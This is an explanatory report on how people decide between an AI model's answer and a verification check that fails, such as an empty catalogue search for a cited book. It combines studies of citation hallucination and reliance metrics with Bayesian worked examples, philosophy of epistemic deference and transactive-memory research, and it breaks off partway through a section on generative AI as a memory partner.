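# How people allocate epistemic authority to AI when verification fails

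## What does it mean to treat an AI as an authority, and what is a failed check?

People use AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude to look up facts. About a quarter of ChatGPT queries are requests for information, according to earlier research cited in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). Some users then try to confirm the answer elsewhere, and sometimes fail. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a good history of lighthouses and gets a title and an author. She searches her library's catalogue for the title and finds no record. She can believe the chatbot, believe the catalogue, or leave the matter open.

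Several fields study parts of this situation. Psychologists study transactive memory, a shared memory system in which each partner remembers who knows what instead of remembering everything. They also study metamemory, which is a person's knowledge of what they know, how well they remember it and where else to find it, and source monitoring, which is how a person decides where a memory or idea came from. Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments on AI advice and build provenance interfaces, which display the sources behind an AI answer or behind each claim in it. Philosophers ask when a person should defer at all.

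A person gives a source epistemic authority when they believe something because the source says it. If the reader believes the lighthouse book exists only because the chatbot named it, the chatbot is an authority for her on that point. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a more demanding definition by the philosopher Jäger, which requires that the source really be in a much better position than the person, in a given domain and at a given time, and that the person recognise this. By that standard, a model that makes up titles is not an authority on which books exist, however firmly the reader believes it. Experiments on users mostly observe the authority people give a model, and researchers have to measure separately whether the model deserves it.

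That standing can differ from one subject to the next. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises work by Yang and Ma, who identify five kinds of relationship that users form with AI, from using it as an instrument to letting it displace other authorities. They find that these relationships vary with task, domain and expertise. Deference also varies in degree. A reader may let the AI's answer replace her own reasons, which Lange calls preemption, and she will then disregard the empty catalogue. Or she may treat the answer as one reason among others, in which case she has to decide how much the empty catalogue counts.

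Trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes it as an expectation, under uncertainty, that a system will help its users. Reliance is acting on an AI answer. The reader relies on the chatbot if she puts the lighthouse book in her bibliography, whether or not she trusts it to help her.

Authority, trust and reliance can occur separately. The reader may believe on the chatbot's word that the book exists, but still leave it out because her publisher wants a catalogue number. Or she may doubt that it exists, but include it anyway because the deadline is tonight. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but they also rely on systems to save time or effort.

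Self-reports are a separate kind of evidence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, while 42% copied formatted references without checking them. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 29% were in both groups, though the references they copied may not all have come from an AI.

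### When a check fails

A check is anything a user does to test an AI answer, such as recalling, reasoning, searching or opening a cited source. A failed check is one that does not confirm the answer. It may still be a very good check. If the chatbot made up the lighthouse book, a catalogue search that finds nothing has given the correct result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates attempted from successful verification and defines success as detecting an error, so a successful verification in that paper is a failed check in this report.

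Sometimes a source contradicts the answer, for instance when the catalogue lists the title under a different author. The model may have described a real book wrongly, as models often do. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply missing references for 69 biomedical passages. Even when a model produced a real paper with a working identifier, the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the others. But the source may also be wrong, or the facts may have changed. Yazan and colleagues asked participants which country has the most forest per head. The right answer was Suriname during the experiment and Guyana soon afterwards, so anyone who checked later would have found a source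 contradicting an answer that was correct when it was given.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have invented the item or the search may have missed a real one. This was the most common outcome in the study by Topaz and colleagues, with 55.4% of 24,518 responses naming a paper that the researchers could not find. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The researchers called a paper "fabricated" if they found no match in four indexes after reviewing near matches by hand. They acknowledge that they could have labelled a real paper this way if no index listed it or if the model had heavily reworded its title.

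A search may also miss a source that exists. The *Important notice* on AI-generated references from the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells users that when a document can't be found, the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or an AI may have invented it. A librarian remarks in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that some real items, such as zines and broadcasts, may never enter a catalogue.

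Automated checkers also misread empty searches. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that flag false references and found that they wrongly flagged 4% to 70% of real ones, depending on the tool. The tool with the 4% rate, a plain lookup of identifiers, caught only 22% of the false references. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 97% of the false references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the real ones, up from 41%. Models with database access tended to flag an entry as soon as a single lookup returned no match.

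A check is inconclusive when it finds something relevant but doesn't settle whether the AI was right. The reader might find a lighthouse book whose title differs by one word from the one the chatbot gave. Either the model garbled a real title or it invented a similar one, and Kim and colleagues class such near misses among the hardest errors to detect. Sometimes the wording of the question makes a check inconclusive. Yazan and colleagues asked which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. None had, but a search brought up investments that met some of the conditions, made either in 2025 by the wrong kind of company or in another year by an investment firm. A user who stops at the first partial match may think the check has confirmed the answer.

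There are also checks that the user cannot carry out. The only copy of a book may be in a library abroad, or the user may not know its language. The user may also lack the expertise needed. Topaz and colleagues did not judge whether the real papers supported the passages in question, because that takes expert review, and a lay reader with the paper open faces the same difficulty. Such a check is completely inconclusive, because the user learns about her own limits and nothing about the model. Judgment suspension, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" when the evidence is not enough, is always possible, though experiments do not always offer it as an option.

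### Overreliance, underreliance and calibration

Overreliance means accepting incorrect AI answers, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Calibrated reliance means accepting answers more often when they are right than when they are wrong, with confidence that matches accuracy.

Suppose a user receives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. She accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 4, so her underreliance is 5%. She also accepts 16 of the wrong ones, so her overreliance is 80%. In total she accepts 92 answers, and 83% of those are right, which does not look unreasonable for a model that is right 80% of the time.

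But of the eight answers she rejected, four were right and four were wrong, so her rejections were no more accurate than a coin flip. The table compares her with a user who accepts everything and an invented third user who is more selective. An answer counts as well handled if the user accepts it when it is right or rejects it when it is wrong.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Well handled |
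|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| User in the example | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| More selective user | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The user in the example checks answers but does no better than the one who never checks. The selective user wrongly rejects twice as many right answers as she does and still does better. Overall acceptance doesn't show this because right answers make up most of the total. A total of 92 could consist of all 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, or of 72 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Overall acceptance also doesn't indicate how she would do with a worse model. If only half of the answers were right and her habits stayed the same, she would accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 16.

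Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well a person can distinguish two things and how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is zero when a person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when a person generally tends to accept advice. In both formulas, z turns a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. The user in the example has d′ = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 and c = −1.24, while the selective user has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of only −0.22.

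*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) instead defines a hit as an error that the person catches, which leaves d′ the same and reverses the sign of c. It treats overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A warning that made the user reject more answers of every kind would change c, reducing her overreliance but increasing her underreliance. Only something that helped her tell correct answers from incorrect ones would raise d′.

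Calibration also depends on confidence. If a user feels 95% sure of each answer she accepts, and 83% of them are right, she is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's. The user in the example scores 92%. Agreement doesn't measure whether the AI was right or whether the person would have given the same answer alone.

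Researchers can address the first omission by measuring people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions each and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could also search elsewhere. Trust in chatbots that was one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out in the pooled results, so trust appeared to make no difference. They cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been right on four questions in five, trust would probably have looked helpful. Participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience during it may have affected the ratings.

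Split accuracy still does not show what the advice changed. For that, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then revise if they wished. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. It does not distinguish good switches from bad ones, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, also reports two narrower ratios:

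- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer. Counting every accepted wrong answer as overreliance would include these cases, even though the AI didn't change the person's answer. For numerical answers, researchers can also measure weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who dates a book to 1950, sees the AI's estimate of 1970 and settles on 1965 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

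All these measures of change require a first answer, which people don't have when they ask a chatbot for a fact they can't recall. The lighthouse reader, for example, had no title in mind to switch from. An experimenter could have her guess first, but that would change the task.

Confidence ratings and trust scales are easy to collect, but neither can replace measures of behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported a more satisfying experience with an AI search tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Confidence ratings become informative once researchers compare them with the accuracy of each answer. Trust scales usually measure trust in a system in general, and Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

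Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured skepticism or verification directly. Yazan and colleagues recorded more than most, using a browser extension to log every page participants opened. But the log doesn't show whether a page confirmed or contradicted the chatbot's answer. The questions also had four options and no "I don't know", so participants who would have suspended judgment had to guess. An experiment on failed checks has to control or record what participants found when they checked, as well as whether the AI was right.

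## When is it reasonable to believe the AI over one's own failed check?

Whether it is reasonable to believe the AI depends mainly on how often the check would have failed even if the AI were right. Suppose the lighthouse reader knows from experience that about 80% of the books this chatbot names are real. Before she searches, she should think the lighthouse book has about an 80% chance of being real. If the catalogue then shows no record, she has to decide how far to lower that figure.

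Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, compares the two possible explanations of an empty search. Let p be her belief before the search, s the share of real books that the search finds, and f the share of invented books for which it turns up a false match. The chance that the book is real and the search misses it is p(1 − s). The chance that the chatbot invented it and the search finds nothing is (1 − p)(1 − f). After an empty search, her belief should be:

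p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In this example, either check would wrongly confirm 1% of invented books. If the catalogue finds 95% of real books and her search fails, the formula gives a probability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.198), or about 0.17, that the book is real. If she is on a train and can't search the catalogue, her only check is whether she recognises the title. She has read a little about lighthouses and would recognise 30% of the real books. If she doesn't recognise this title, the probability that the book is real is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.198), or about 0.74.

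The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 titles from the chatbot, of which 800 are real and 200 invented.

| | Catalogue | Vague memory |
|---|---|---|
| Real books found or recognised | 760 | 240 |
| Invented books found or recognised | 2 | 2 |
| Real books missed | 40 | 560 |
| Invented books not found | 198 | 198 |
| Share of real books among failed checks | 17% | 74% |

If she believes the chatbot every time her check fails, she will be wrong about 198 books, whichever check she uses. If she believes the check instead, she will be wrong about 40 books using the catalogue and 560 using her memory. She is therefore right to believe the chatbot over her memory, but not over the catalogue. With these numbers, a book that fails a check is more likely to be invented than real only if the check finds more than about 75% of real books.

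A weak check can still be worth making. Of the 242 titles she recognises, 240 are real, so recognising a title should raise her belief that it is real to 0.99. Failing to recognise a title is only weak evidence that it is invented, because she often fails to recognise real books. The 0.99 figure depends on her almost never "recognising" an invented title, which is optimistic for titles that sound familiar.

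### What the calculation depends on

The reader's starting belief matters as much as the quality of her check. The next table uses the same two checks and changes only the model's accuracy.

| Belief before the check | After an empty catalogue search | After failing to recognise the title |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

If a model is right 99% of the time, an empty search in a good catalogue is more likely to mean that the search missed the book than that the book doesn't exist. But people should trust even a vague memory over a model that is right only half the time, as in some experiments that make the AI wrong by design. The accuracy that matters is the model's accuracy on the same kind of question, because a chatbot may almost never make up a title when asked about famous novels but often do so when asked about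 regional histories.

The check's reliability also depends on the kind of item. A catalogue that finds 95% of all books may find far fewer pamphlets, and if it never lists a kind of item, failing to find one there should leave the reader's belief at 0.80. She can estimate how often the catalogue finds lighthouse books by searching for twenty that she knows are real. If she thinks it is equally likely to find 95% or 30% of them, she should average the two miss rates, 5% and 70%. Her belief then falls to 0.60, and suspending judgment is sensible.

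Whether she should include the book also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If putting an invented book in her bibliography is three times as bad as leaving out a real one, she should include a title only when she is more than 75% sure it exists. At 74%, she can reasonably think that the book probably exists and still leave it out.

The formula also explains when "I would have heard of it" is a good argument. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it by now. Goldberg points out that such reasoning is often justified. For example, a fan who worries that a team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of news as evidence that the trade hasn't happened yet. But the fall in poverty had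 received relatively little coverage, so the friend could easily have missed it.

In the formula, s is the share of true facts of that kind that the person would have heard. It is high for the fan and low for the friend. A specialist who knows 95% of lighthouse books can therefore reject an unfamiliar title for much the same reason as the catalogue user. A casual reader can't, even if she feels just as sure she would have heard of it.

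### Why a second check may add little

Suppose the reader finds nothing in the catalogue and tries another library's catalogue, which also lists 95% of real books. If the two miss books independently, a second empty search lowers her belief that the book is real from 0.17 to 0.01. But if the second library copied its records from the first, it will lack every book that the first one lacks, so her belief should stay at 0.17 however many such catalogues she searches. If the second catalogue lacks half of the real books missing from the first, her belief falls to about 0.09.

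A confirmation can be just as redundant. Say that, after the empty search, she asks the chatbot whether the book exists. Whatever led the model to invent a title may also lead it to confirm that title. Suppose it answers yes for 95% of real books and 90% of invented ones. Its yes should raise her belief only from 0.17 to 0.18. If she asks a librarian who would confirm 95% of real books and 1% of invented ones, a yes should raise her belief to 0.95. The strength of a yes depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 95 to 1 for the librarian and barely above 1 for the chatbot.

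These rates are invented, and real models will differ. A model that searches a library database before it replies is a more independent check than one that relies on its training alone, if it reports the result accurately. A different model may be less independent than it appears if its developers trained it on much of the same text. Even a website that lists the book adds little if its owner copied the reference from a chatbot.

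### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have long debated a more general version of this question, usually about human experts. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, defends preemption, the view that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that those other reasons don't disappear. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may know that she is late and that a ticket is expensive, but she doesn't weigh those facts in deciding to stop.

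The main argument for letting an authority's judgment replace one's own is based on track records. Suppose an authority is wrong less often than I am, and I make up my own mind before giving its verdict some extra weight. When the extra weight persuades me to agree, I err as rarely as the authority does, but when I still disagree, I err at my own higher rate. Raz concludes that I can match the authority's performance only if I let its judgment replace mine every time.

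This works well for the reader on the train. She judges 800 of the 1,000 titles correctly if she always believes the chatbot, compared with 438 if she goes by whether she recognises them. But Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, and the catalogue provides some. If she went by the catalogue, she would judge 958 titles correctly, 158 more than if she always deferred to the chatbot.

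Zagzebski can reply that the chatbot is then no authority for this reader on which books exist. She considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the physician less than she trusts her own belief that this is too many, so she may stop treating the physician as an authority. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) gives an everyday example of resolving such a conflict, in which she seems to remember turning off the sprinklers, hears them come on, and immediately gives up the memory. Harder conflicts require what she calls conscientious reflection, or using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth. After reflecting this way, the reader could decide to trust the catalogue over the chatbot.

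Lackey objects that a person is already weighing evidence when she compares a claim with her background information to see whether its source is still an authority. If the reader had set aside everything except the chatbot's word, the empty catalogue search couldn't make her doubt it. Replacement also gives her no clear guidance if she regards both the chatbot and the catalogue as authorities, since she would have to weigh one against the other.

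According to Lackey, the track-record argument doesn't require replacement either, because an authority's word could be strong enough to outweigh everything else. This is true for the reader on the train, since weighing leads her to believe the chatbot about every title, just as replacement does. At first, weighing differs only in that her confidence falls to 0.74 when she fails to recognise a title. That difference matters if she then asks three friends who each know 30% of lighthouse books, and whose reading doesn't systematically overlap with hers or one another's. If none of them recognises the title either, her confidence should fall to 0.50. If she had disregarded each weak check as it came, she would have missed that together they made a fairly strong one.

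Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn always to predict green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on only 75% of trials, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time. The reader would make the same mistake if she believed the chatbot about a random 74% of unfamiliar titles and rejected the rest. She would be right about 61% of the titles, whereas always believing the chatbot would make her right about 74%. But this is an argument against choosing at random which answers to reject. A person who weighs the evidence and accepts the more probable answer does as well as the rats, and she can do better when a good check gives her a reason to depart from the usual answer.

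A better defence of replacement is that people may weigh badly. Lackey acknowledges the appeal of deferring when one's own judgment is biased, and gives the example of someone who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. The biases that distort this person's first judgment may also distort the weighing. The reader on the train could make a similar mistake. If she thinks she would recognise 90% of real lighthouse books but would actually recognise only 30%, she will lower her belief to 0.29 and reject a book that is probably real. Deferring would prevent that error, but with the catalogue it would leave her believing in a book that is probably invented. Whether people should weigh or defer in practice therefore depends partly on how well they know the quality of their own checks.

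### Narrower forms of deference

Some philosophers who defend replacement limit which reasons an expert's word replaces. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that it replaces only reasons from the expert's own domain, and that expertise is tied to particular methods. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing with the naked eye that it has arrived. Similarly, the chatbot may have information about many more lighthouse books than the reader does, so her failure to recognise a title should carry no weight. But it has no such advantage in reading a catalogue, so her failed search there can still count. Grundmann also notes that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence available to the layperson, which isn't true of a chatbot that answered without searching.

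Understood this way, this version agrees with Bayes' rule about which source to believe in both cases, but only if the catalogue search counts as outside the chatbot's domain. If the domain is "which books exist", the search is evidence from within it, and the reader would have to disregard it. The weighing view doesn't require deciding what falls within the domain.

Grundmann also warns against rejecting a claim merely because it seems absurd. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it could stand about 1.9 metres above the surface all the way round, though most people think it would still lie almost on the ground. So a lighthouse title that sounds made up is only weak evidence that it was, unless the reader is good at telling real titles from invented ones by their sound. Grundmann also describes a calculator that displays "2+2=5". The user should trust her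 own sum, because people almost never get this one wrong. But if the calculator contradicted her mental multiplication of two four-digit numbers, she should doubt herself.

Lange applies the weighing view to AI. A user should defer by default to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
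- Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

An empty search in a good catalogue clearly falls under the last of these, and arguably under the third, if a catalogue can stand in for a human or AI authority. The vague memory falls under neither, since the reader has no particular reason to think she knows a book that the model has no information about. But a chatbot that invents one title in five makes recurring errors, so under the second condition she should reconsider in both cases. The formula gives 0.17 and 0.74, while the condition doesn't specify how much she should lower her belief.

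Lange argues that AI makes the dangers of replacement worse. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already taken their reasons into account, and it rarely shows hesitation that would alert them when it has not. Lange suggests that a user with new evidence can ask the AI for an updated assessment or weigh the evidence herself. Asking again is more useful if she tells the chatbot that her search for the book found nothing, because this gives it new information. Her belief should still depend on how well the model's second answers distinguish real books from invented ones.

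*Credible LLMs* (2025) defends the weighing view for a different reason, that only weighing can secure meaningful human control over AI advice. That argument would apply even where deference produced more true beliefs. It supports keeping the reader involved, but it can't show that her memory deserves more weight.

### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

All these views assume that people can defer to a chatbot. On a standard account they cannot, because an authority must know or understand more than the novice, and language models lack the beliefs that knowledge requires. The philosopher Rico Hauswald nevertheless sees close parallels between how novices relate to experts and how users relate to AI. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out the three responses that Hauswald considers: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or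 change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators only if they are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition reduces authority to mere reliability, and so counts tree rings as authorities because they reliably indicate a tree's age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise rejects the inference from high predictive accuracy to genuine expertise. But a definition this broad is convenient for the reader because it also covers the catalogue. She can compare both sources by how often each is right, without first settling whether either knows anything.

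Bell proposes keeping the concepts we use for people and reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, unless a relevant difference prevents this. A layperson can choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell argues that the same considerations apply to two AI systems, since the differences between people and machines don't affect these signs of who is likely to be right. These considerations would also lead the reader to prefer a good catalogue to the chatbot, and the chatbot to her vague memory. Agreement among several chatbots would count for less if they shared errors.

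Mizrahi argues that if models are "bullshit machines", their outputs don't deserve epistemic respect, and that if they can't be accountable for what they produce, they can't be authorities. The first argument is strongest when nobody knows how often the model is right. A reader who knows that 80% of a model's titles are real can use that figure even if the model has no concern for truth. Accountability still matters, because a librarian who vouches for a book can explain where the record came from and correct a mistake. That may be a good reason to ask one before the bibliography goes to print.

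## How do people come to treat a machine as the better memory partner?

To apply Bayes' rule to a failed check, the lighthouse reader needs to know how often the chatbot is right and how many lighthouse books she would recognise herself. She has to judge both from experience, as people judge what their spouses and colleagues know. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner, with Giuliano and Hertel, proposed transactive memory as a theory of how people do this with each other. Researchers have since applied the theory to search engines and, more recently, to generative AI.

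### How partners share a memory

Suppose Ana looks after a couple's money and Ben keeps track of birthdays. Wegner's theory describes their shared memory in three steps:

- **Encoding:** Ana and Ben learn who knows what, by talking, by noticing who did what, or by agreeing that one of them will be responsible for a subject.
- **Storage:** New information goes to the responsible partner. When a letter comes from the bank, Ben gives it to Ana and only has to remember that she has it.
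- **Retrieval:** When Ben needs the account number, he recalls that money is Ana's subject and asks her. If she doesn't know, she may know who does.

A good answer strengthens Ben's habit of asking Ana. If the answer turns out to be wrong, he goes back to the first step and revises his view of what she knows.

Ben's metamemory makes this possible by letting him recognize when to ask Ana. It also covers notebooks and files, for which he remembers a label and a location instead of the contents. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) cites Wegner's description of shared metamemory as a directory of "who knows what".

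People can also learn who knows what without talking to each other. Liang and colleagues found that groups who trained together on a task remembered the procedure better and made fewer errors than groups whose members trained separately. Moreland and Myaskovsky later replaced joint training with a written ranking of each member's skills, and this also improved performance.

Later researchers, following Kyle Lewis, usually measure transactive memory by three signs. Partners know different things (specialization), combine what they know smoothly (coordination), and are confident that each other's contributions are reliable (credibility). Credibility is the closest to epistemic authority. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) treats it as the process that regulates when students rely on a model and when they verify its output.

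People can leave a fact with a partner without thinking that the partner has the better memory. Ben may have an excellent memory for numbers and still leave the account details to Ana because it saves him effort. Psychologists call this offloading. He ranks Ana above himself only if he thinks she is more likely to be right, and that ranking matters when her answer conflicts with what he remembers.

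### The search-engine experiments

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published four experiments on whether people use computers as external memory. The first tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Harvard students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate each word's colour while holding a six-digit number in memory. In this variant of the Stroop task, people should respond more slowly to a word whose meaning is on their mind. The students were slower on computer words such as "Google" than on words such as "Target", especially after hard questions.

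In the other three experiments, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. In the second experiment, the researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved remembered fewer, and telling participants to memorise them made no significant difference. In the third, participants had to recognise the statements and say whether the computer had saved each one, and where. In the fourth, the computer put each statement in a folder with a generic name such as "facts" or "items", and participants remembered the folders better than the statements.

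Wegner concluded, in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, that "we become part of the system and we end up trusting it." The experiments are better evidence that people become part of the system than that they trust it, because participants had read every statement themselves and the computer never gave them an answer to believe or doubt. *The Psychologist* also pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that people might have remembered just as little after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend.

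The first experiment has not replicated. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes a project in which a large team repeated 21 findings from *Science* and *Nature*, and this was one of eight that failed. Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word several times, asked for the six-digit number only once per block, and used computer words chosen in 2006. Hesselmann tried again with these points corrected in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020), replacing words such as "Altavista" with pre-tested ones such as "WhatsApp" and showing each word only once.

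After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took 821 milliseconds on average to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a follow-up question said they would normally look up a hard question online. People can therefore intend to look up hard questions online even if those questions don't automatically make them think of the internet, at least as far as this test can detect.

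Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper, which doesn't make clear whether 46 or 69 students took part. The main text reports the key result for only four words, two of them computer words. Each student apparently saw each word only once after easy questions and once after hard ones. With so few measurements, a chance difference could easily look like an effect.

The saving experiments have held up better, but with a condition. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that people remembered erased statements better than saved ones only if a practice round had first shown them that saving worked. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. A second experiment repeated the result for reliable saving across ten topics. The condition fits Wegner's theory well, since people should leave information only with a partner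 they have found dependable. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* instead presents it as another reason to doubt the original findings.

Benjamin Storm, whose laboratory ran the Santa Cruz experiments, reports that saving old information on a computer can also make new information easier to learn. This benefit likewise disappeared when people had reason to think the saving process was unreliable.

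Other evidence for the effect is uneven. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023) again found that people recalled less of the information they expected to be saved, but it had only 20 participants. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate effect overall. The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the measures included recall, brain activity and people's opinions of their own intelligence. An average across such different measures is a poor estimate of how much people forget when they save a fact. The analysis also left out unpublished studies, which may have found smaller effects. One of its more useful findings is that people who know more are less susceptible.

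Offloading makes a failed check weaker evidence against the machine's answer, even if people never rank the machine above themselves. Suppose the lighthouse reader stops memorising titles because she can always ask the chatbot, and the share of real books she recognises falls from 30% to 10%. If the chatbot is still right about 80% of titles, her confidence that a title she doesn't recognise is real should be 0.78 instead of 0.74. She has slightly more reason to side with the chatbot because her own check has become worse.

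### Mistaking online information for one's own knowledge

She may not notice that her check has become worse. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments in which searching online raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. The first, as Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* describes it, recruited about 200 Americans. Half looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, and the other half worked them out without outside sources. Both groups then rated how well they could answer other questions, which they had not looked up, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

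People whose searches returned no results still rated their knowledge more highly than people who had not searched, according to the University of Florida's *Google this you’re not as smart as you think you are*. The rise in self-rated knowledge therefore did not come simply from learning something in the search. A search that finds nothing should make a person less sure of a claim, but it may make her feel better informed. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found that people who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain than people who read the same explanations without searching.

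Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found similar results in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Participants who answered general knowledge questions with Google agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have a better memory than most people" than those who relied on their own knowledge. The Google users also overestimated how well they would do on a later quiz without Google.

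In another of Ward's experiments, participants answered 50 questions and then saw them again with 20 new ones mixed in. They had to say whether they had answered each one from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that people who had used Google made more mistakes than people who had used Wikipedia, and more often credited their own memory with an answer they had found online. Ward argues that Google delivers answers so quickly and smoothly that people forget they needed help.

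These studies measured how people rate themselves, and a person can overrate herself while still thinking that Google has far more information. If anything, overrating her memory should make her choose the machine's answer over her own too rarely, like the reader on the train who overestimates how many lighthouse books she would recognise. Neither Fisher and colleagues nor Ward tested this, because their participants did not have to choose between a remembered answer and a conflicting one from a machine.

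People may respond differently to a machine that talks than to a search engine. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments on people who looked up information through a digital agent, a program that answers in conversation. In the first, using a search engine raised people's opinion of their own memory and thinking, but using an agent did not. In the second, people who used an agent with human features may have rated themselves lower than those who used a plainer agent or thought alone. The proposed explanation is that people can more easily tell their own knowledge from the machine's when someone else seems to be answering.

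If so, chatbot users may judge their own memories more accurately than Google users do, and give them more appropriate weight. But when people rate themselves lower after talking to a humanlike agent, it could also be an early sign that they rank the agent above themselves. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the lower ratings could be either more accurate or too modest.

Using a machine once also makes people more likely to use it again. In experiments by Storm and colleagues, people who had just used the internet to answer hard questions were more likely to use it for later ones, even fairly easy ones. A machine may become the preferred memory partner partly because people ask it before they try to remember. They can do this because asking is quick, whether or not they expect their own memory to fail.

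### Generative AI as a partner

A search engine mostly points to what other people have written, while a language model writes its own answer. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers, for 29 minutes on average, about working with generative AI. Eleven of them used it daily or almost daily. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and compared these with the three signs of transactive memory.

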